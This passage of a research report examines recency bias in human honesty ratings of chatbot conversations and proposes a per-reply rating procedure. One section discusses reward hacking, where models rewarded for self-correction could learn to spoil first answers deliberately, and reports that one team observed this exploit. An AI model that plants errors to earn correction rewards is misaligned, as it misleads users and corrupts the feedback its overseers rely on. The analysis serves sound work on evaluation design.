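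With both questions on one screen, annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive. The other layouts produced between 54.4% and 59.0%.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout, using BERT, an older language model. They tested every classifier on 750 other tweets, using the combined labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive tweets and the accuracy on the rest) was 77.2% for the classifier from the one-screen layout and 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets. Agreement between pairs of classifiers on offensive language ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

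A change in layout can therefore change the resulting model. It is less clear that each classifier learned labelling patterns specific to its own layout, because classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. Each layout also had different annotators, who would have disagreed somewhat even if they had used the same layout. The experiment used single tweets, so it supports a general link between labelling conditions and models but provides no evidence about recency across turns.

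### Late corrections and early errors in trained models

No published study appears to show that recency bias in human labels led a trained model to correct itself late or to tell more falsehoods early on. The nearest evidence comes from training in which a program, rather than human labels, is used to check the answers.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to answer a question, argue against their answer, and then decide on a final one. They point out that rewarding a model for repairing a flawed answer gives it an incentive to spoil its first answer so that it can repair it. They say they have observed this exploit in their own code, but don't describe the runs in which it occurred.

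The reported results showed no sign that models learned to spoil their first answers. Average first-answer accuracy across nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. The reward formula may help explain why. A model earns 2.4 points if it starts with the right answer, correctly rejects a bad objection and keeps its answer. It earns the same if it starts with a wrong answer, correctly rejects a bad objection and then finds the right answer. Spoiling the first answer therefore gains nothing and risks a wrong final answer.

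Kumar and colleagues had encountered nearly the opposite problem. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model learned to make its first attempt as good as possible and then barely changed it, so they added a bonus for improving between attempts. Abbasloo and Cheng reran this method with the bonus set at ten times the change in score. A wrong answer followed by a right one earned 11 points in total, while two right answers earned 2. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 55.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than before.

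Even a large reward for late corrections doesn't always produce bad openings. The training may have been too short for the model to learn the strategy of making errors early and correcting them later, and its first stage was designed to keep first answers close to the original model's. A chatbot trained for longer on open-ended conversations would have more opportunity to learn that strategy. But even if a model never learned to make errors on purpose, recency bias in the labels could leave it making more false statements early in a conversation, because training would discourage them less.

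## Which rating procedures reduce the bias?

The most promising remedy is to have raters score each reply separately or list the false statements, then combine those records into a verdict using a formula the developer chose beforehand. Raters then don't have to weigh the turns against each other themselves. In one study of auditors, having people review their own work also removed the recency effect. In another experiment, training people to assess the evidence did not remove it. Most of this research concerns auditing or film recommendations, so applying it to honesty ratings of AI conversations requires some inference.

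### Scoring each reply and combining the scores

Suppose a rater gives each of six replies a score from 1 to 5. A program can then work out the overall score:

overall score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + w5·x5 + w6·x6

Here x1 is the score for turn 1 and w1 is its weight, and so on, with the weights adding up to 1. If the weights are equal, a false answer lowers the overall score by the same amount at turn 2 as at turn 6. A developer who thinks endings matter more can raise w6, and other people can see and dispute that choice.

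An equal average is a poor way to score honesty, though. If the false ferry time scores 1 and the other five replies score 5, the average is 4.3. With the same single error in fifty replies, it would be 4.9, so a chatbot could offset a false reply by talking more. The lowest score and the number of false replies would both be 1 in either conversation. The choice among these formulas depends on the project's rule about corrections.

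Scoring every reply takes more work. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) warn in *Context Does Matter* that labelling a long dialogue turn by turn can tire annotators, who have to keep track of the conversation while they score it. Some researchers reduce the load by having people rate only a random sample of replies. This is reasonable for estimating average quality but risky for assessing honesty. If raters see 10 replies out of 50, they have an 80% chance of missing the only false one.

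The benefit may also disappear if the same person then gives an overall score. Smith and colleagues' crowdworkers did this, and their final scores followed the later replies more closely. Teams that also want an overall impression should get it from different raters and keep it separate.

### Does judging every item make recency worse?

In the experiments on belief updating, recency appeared most reliably when people gave a judgment after every piece of evidence, which seems to be an argument against per-turn ratings. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996) had auditors read two favourable and two unfavourable pieces of evidence about a company's internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors in its accounts. The auditors revised their belief that the controls would work after each piece. Their final beliefs also showed recency, and the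 effect seemed no smaller among the more experienced auditors.

But these auditors were revising a single judgment, so the answer they gave right after reading the fourth piece of evidence was also their final one. When a rater scores each reply separately, the last score covers only the last reply.

Suppose a rater keeps a running honesty score over a six-turn conversation and moves it halfway towards each new reply's score. If every reply scores 5 except for a 1 at turn 2, the running score falls from 5 to 3, then recovers to 4.9 by the end. If the 1 comes at turn 6 instead, the running score ends at 3. If the rater scored each reply separately, the average would be 4.3 in both cases.

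This answer to the objection is an inference, because Jensen and colleagues had no group that scored each piece of evidence on its own. Qiao and Lagnado came closer by also asking about each piece separately, but those answers may have shifted with what people had already read. If scores for single replies shift in the same way, a formula will combine biased scores. A direct test would give two groups the same transcripts and have one group revise a running score while the other scores each reply alone.

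### Rating replies in random order

If raters see the replies in random order, no turn always comes last. A reply may still affect the score of the one shown after it, but which reply comes next varies, so the effect acts more like noise than bias.

*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) compared random and natural order using recordings of 28 people talking about topics such as an embarrassing moment. The researchers cut these monologues into utterances averaging about 12 seconds and kept 2,574 after leaving out very short and very long ones. Crowdworkers rated how positive and how excited the speaker sounded. Some heard utterances from all the speakers in random order, while others heard each monologue's utterances in their original order. Eight workers rated each utterance in each condition, and none could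 change an earlier rating.

The workers disagreed with each other roughly 5% less when the order was random, but their ratings were slightly closer to the speakers' own reports of how they had felt when the order was natural. For recordings made outside the exam period, the workers' excitement ratings differed from the speakers' reports by an average of 1.67 points in natural order and 1.82 in random order.

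Workers may not have been more accurate when they rated utterances in natural order. Speakers rated their feelings once per answer, and an answer contained about ten utterances. If early utterances influenced how workers rated later ones, the workers' ratings would drift towards a single value for the whole answer. Those ratings could then be closer to the speaker's single rating even if the workers judged individual utterances less well.

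Jaiswal and colleagues found that presentation order changes ratings of single items. They didn't test whether late utterances weighed more than early ones, so their results don't show that shuffling removes recency effects.

Shuffling can also make a reply impossible to judge. In turn 5 of the ferry conversation, the chatbot withdraws a statement that the rater may not have seen. Raters therefore need to see some of the earlier conversation with each reply, even when the replies appear in random order.

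### How much of the conversation should raters see?

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro and colleagues varied how much of the earlier conversation crowdworkers saw. They used 40 film dialogues like those in their 2022 study, again with a person making the recommendations. Three workers judged whether each recommendation was relevant to the request, and three judged how useful the reply was to the user.

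The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| What workers saw before the reply | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Current exchange only | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Current exchange and the user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Workers rated more replies as relevant and useful when they saw no earlier messages. Siro and colleagues suggest that people without enough information to fault a reply assume it is good. Seeing earlier messages changed the labels as well as the level of agreement. Workers who saw no earlier messages and workers who saw seven gave the same usefulness label in only 15% of cases. Random guessing among the three grades would produce about 33%, so the extra context seems to have shifted the labels systematically.

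Showing raters the user's first request produced the highest agreement and required very little reading. It worked well because these users usually asked for one kind of film and kept to it. It might help less in the ferry conversation, where the user first asked for a walking route and didn't mention boats. The study had no ratings from the original users, so it can't show which version was most accurate. With only 40 dialogues, some of the differences in agreement could be due to chance.

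The researchers also tried GPT-4 summaries of the conversation. Agreement was 0.60 for relevance and 0.63 for usefulness, lower than with the user's first request. Summaries would be especially unsuitable for rating honesty, because they can leave out a false statement or correct it without indicating the change.

Seeing the user's next message can also change how raters score a response. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers rate the usefulness of 100 film recommendations on a scale from 0 to 100, either with or without that message. The median score was 70 without it and 56 with it. Some of those messages showed that the user had already seen the film or disliked something about it, which raters couldn't have known from the request alone.

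The correlation between workers' usefulness ratings and two experts' ratings of user satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66, but the correlation for relevance fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.51. Some workers gave films high relevance scores because the user had accepted them, even though they didn't match the request.

A similar mistake would matter more in an honesty rating. If a chatbot wrongly says that the last ferry leaves at eight, the user might reply, "Perfect, we can have dinner first." That reply could make the false answer look better, even though it isn't evidence of when the ferry leaves. Raters should therefore decide whether an answer is true before they see the user's reaction. They need the later messages only to judge whether the chatbot corrected itself and how much the error harmed the user.

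### Listing the false statements first

Before giving any score, raters could quote each false statement, note its turn, and record whether the chatbot later corrected it. They would then have the errors in front of them when scoring, however many replies followed. This should help most if the recency effect comes from raters forgetting earlier turns.

The list also makes disagreements easier to resolve. If two raters gave a conversation a 2 and a 5, their lists would show whether they noticed different things or noticed the same falsehood but applied different rules to its correction. The model judge in Zhang and colleagues' tests of AI agents keeps a similar record, but those tests don't show whether keeping one changes human raters' verdicts.

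Combining lists from several raters catches more false statements. If each rater has a 70% chance of spotting a false statement, and raters miss things independently, at least one of two raters will spot it 91% of the time, and at least one of three will spot it 97% of the time. The combined list also includes every rater's mistaken accusations, so somebody has to check each entry against a source such as the timetable. This fact-checking is probably the most expensive part of the method, although any serious honesty rating needs some of it.

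Separate scores for truthfulness and repair would let raters reward an admission without raising the score for the original statement. But raters may not score the two independently. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, workers who couldn't see the user's next message tended to give usefulness scores similar to their relevance scores, apparently because they had little other information. Raters who like the apology at turn 5 might likewise give the conversation high scores for both truthfulness and repair.

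One precaution is to have raters score truthfulness before they see the correction. Another is to have different people score truthfulness and repair. Developers should also avoid adding the two scores together, because a bonus for repair would reward a chatbot for making errors it can then correct.

### A delay or a second look

Making raters wait before they score a conversation should reduce the advantage of the last turn, but Miller and Campbell's experiment suggests that a long delay may give early turns the advantage instead. Raters may also forget corrections while they wait.

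Having raters review their own judgments looks more promising. *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) studied junior auditors judging whether a company could stay in business (a "going concern" judgment). The auditors showed recency, but a simple technique for reviewing their own judgment eliminated it. Those who used the technique were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their judgment.

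Raters could do the equivalent with a transcript by returning to the early turns, checking the list of false statements, and then confirming or changing their scores. This might take a minute for a six-reply conversation. The experiment used accounting evidence and trained staff, so it doesn't show how much the review would help paid crowdworkers. Raters paid by the item also have a reason to click through the review without reading.

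### Having to explain the judgment

Raters may take more care if they expect to explain their scores. Kennedy tested this with business students and professional auditors in a doctoral dissertation, *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*. Having to justify their judgments eliminated recency among the students. The auditors showed no recency to begin with, and Kennedy suggests they may have carried over habits from their jobs, where they regularly have to justify their work.

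Kennedy treats recency as a bias people can overcome with more effort. Accountability gives them a reason to make that effort, but it doesn't help when they lack the necessary knowledge or memories. It also had no effect on the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one already knows. A rater who has read a correction at turn 5 may find it similarly hard to judge turn 2 as if they hadn't. Hiding the later turns should work better than telling the rater to ignore them.

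The evidence in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) is more mixed. In the study, 86 students and 77 professional regulators read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt organisation. Half suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it, and half suggested otherwise. Participants couldn't take notes or go back to earlier items. Those who read the incriminating half last thought mismanagement more likely.

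Some of these participants were told in their instructions that others would assess their judgment, but many seem to have missed or ignored this. Schillemans therefore ran a third experiment with 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face. That group recalled more information correctly and made fewer mistakes. Schillemans also says that accountability removed the recency effect, but the published results include no figures to support that.

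A line in the instructions may therefore not be enough to make raters feel accountable. A reviewer could discuss a random 5% of each rater's transcripts with that rater, as long as raters know this before they start reading. This would take much less time than reviewing every transcript.

Requiring a written reason for each score costs even less, but the evidence for it is weaker. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, found what their title says, but they didn't test recency. Workers in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* had to justify every rating, and some still called a film relevant because the user had accepted it. That study had no comparison group that rated without giving reasons, so the requirement may have prevented other errors.

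Asking raters for the evidence behind a score is probably more useful than asking for a general explanation. A rater can justify a 5 by writing "The conversation was helpful and honest" without rereading turn 2, but it is harder to quote each false statement without rereading.

### Training, experience and warnings

Recency effects can persist after training. In the 1993 study *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, participants received training meant to help them understand the task as fully as possible and assess each piece of evidence better, but the recency effect remained significant.

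Training raters may not remove recency bias if the bias enters when they combine the evidence. A rater can learn that a false ferry time is a serious error and a good packing list is a minor success, yet give too much weight to whichever came last. Training should still help raters apply the same definitions and find falsehoods, but it shouldn't be a project's only protection against recency bias.

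Experienced raters may show the bias too. Jensen and colleagues found recency effects in auditors regardless of experience, but *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that audit experience reduced them. Even if experience helps auditors, it may not help people who have labelled thousands of conversations without ever learning whether their scores were right.

Warning raters about the bias is easy. The closest test of such a warning concerns the outcome effect, in which people judge a decision more harshly after learning that it turned out badly. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002) tested instructions to reduce this effect in a lawsuit against an auditor. A plain warning was only weakly effective, while instructions that stressed the error or the seriousness of the task worked better.

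For the ferry conversation, warning raters about recency bias would probably do little, because they can't tell how much the last turn has influenced them. Some might ignore the warning, and others might mark down good endings to compensate. Asking them to check every factual claim in turns 1 to 3 before scoring would at least give them a specific task.

### More raters, swapped candidates and repeated items

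Averaging more raters makes a score more reliable but does not remove a bias they share. Discussion among raters may reduce it. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) reports a recency effect in the judgments of individual auditors from large US accounting firms, but the effect was no longer important when auditors judged in groups. One person may remember what another has forgotten, or notice that a colleague is relying too much on the latest evidence.

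Discussion takes several people's time at once, and a confident member can persuade the others to accept a mistake. It may be best to have raters list falsehoods independently, then discuss only the transcripts where their lists differ.

Swapping the order of two candidates costs nothing extra and is worth doing in any comparison, but it deals only with position bias.

Projects can also show a rater the same transcript twice, some days apart, to see how consistent the scores are. To reveal recency effects, the second showing has to change the order of the turns, because a rater who always gives the last turn too much weight will score an exact repeat consistently. For a conversation of unrelated questions, a false answer could come at turn 2 the first time and at turn 6 the second time, with half the raters seeing the two versions in the opposite order.

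A few such repeats can't identify which individual raters are biased. If a person's scores for the same transcript normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1. Ten pairs would measure that person's average shift only to within about 0.6 points. Ten pairs from each of 100 raters would measure the group's average shift to within about 0.06 points if the scores were independent, and somewhat less precisely in practice. Repeats are therefore better for checking the rating procedure than for deciding which raters to dismiss.

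### A form for honesty ratings

A practical procedure could combine the stronger remedies in two readings of the transcript. Before the first reading, the developer chooses a rule for corrections, collects the relevant facts (including, in this case, the ferry timetable), and decides how the program will calculate the result.

In the first reading, raters judge single replies from many conversations in random order. They see the user's question and the earlier messages needed to understand each reply, but not later messages. They mark whether the reply contains a false statement and, if it does, quote that statement.

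Different raters do the second reading. They see the complete transcript in its natural order, together with the combined list of false statements. They add anything that single replies can't reveal, such as a contradiction or a misleading impression built up over several turns. They then record any corrections and give each falsehood a repair score:

- 0 if the chatbot never corrected it.
- 1 if the chatbot gave the right information without admitting the error, or admitted it only after the user pointed it out.
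- 2 if the chatbot openly corrected it before the user pointed it out.

Here is the form for the original ferry conversation:

| Step | Entry for the ferry conversation | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each reply in random order | Turn 2 is false and the other five replies are not | Direct evidence that order changes emotion ratings; inference for honesty |
| Show needed context and hide later messages | The rater of turn 2 sees the question about the ferry but not the correction | Direct evidence from film recommendations; inference for honesty |
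| Quote each false statement | The last ferry leaves at eight (turn 2); the timetable says six | Inference |
| Decide whether it matters | Yes, the user could miss the last boat | The developer's choice of rule |
| Mark any correction | Corrected at turn 5, after two more replies | Inference |
| Score repair separately | 2 out of 2 | Inference |
| Review the entries before submitting | No change | Direct evidence from auditors; inference for transcripts |
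| Calculate the result by formula | One material falsehood, none left uncorrected | The formula fixes the weights; inference that the entries are unbiased |

The conversation fails under a rule against any material falsehood but passes under a rule against uncorrected ones. Raters don't have to decide whether five good replies and a frank admission deserve a 3 or a 4. If the false answer had come at turn 6 and the chatbot had never corrected it, the form would still show one material falsehood but would mark it as uncorrected.

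This procedure takes longer than giving a single score. If the first reading takes 30 seconds per reply, the second takes three minutes and the review takes one, rating the ferry conversation takes about seven minutes in total with one rater at each stage. A developer with a large collection could use the full procedure on a random sample and compare the results with quicker whole-conversation ratings. If late falsehoods lower the quicker ratings much more than early ones do, and the full procedure doesn't show the same gap, the quicker ratings probably have a recency bias.

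For training, the program can turn two completed forms into a preference label. It should choose the conversation with fewer material falsehoods and use the repair scores only to break ties. A chatbot that gives the right ferry time from the start then ranks above one that corrects itself at turn 5, which ranks above one that never corrects its error.
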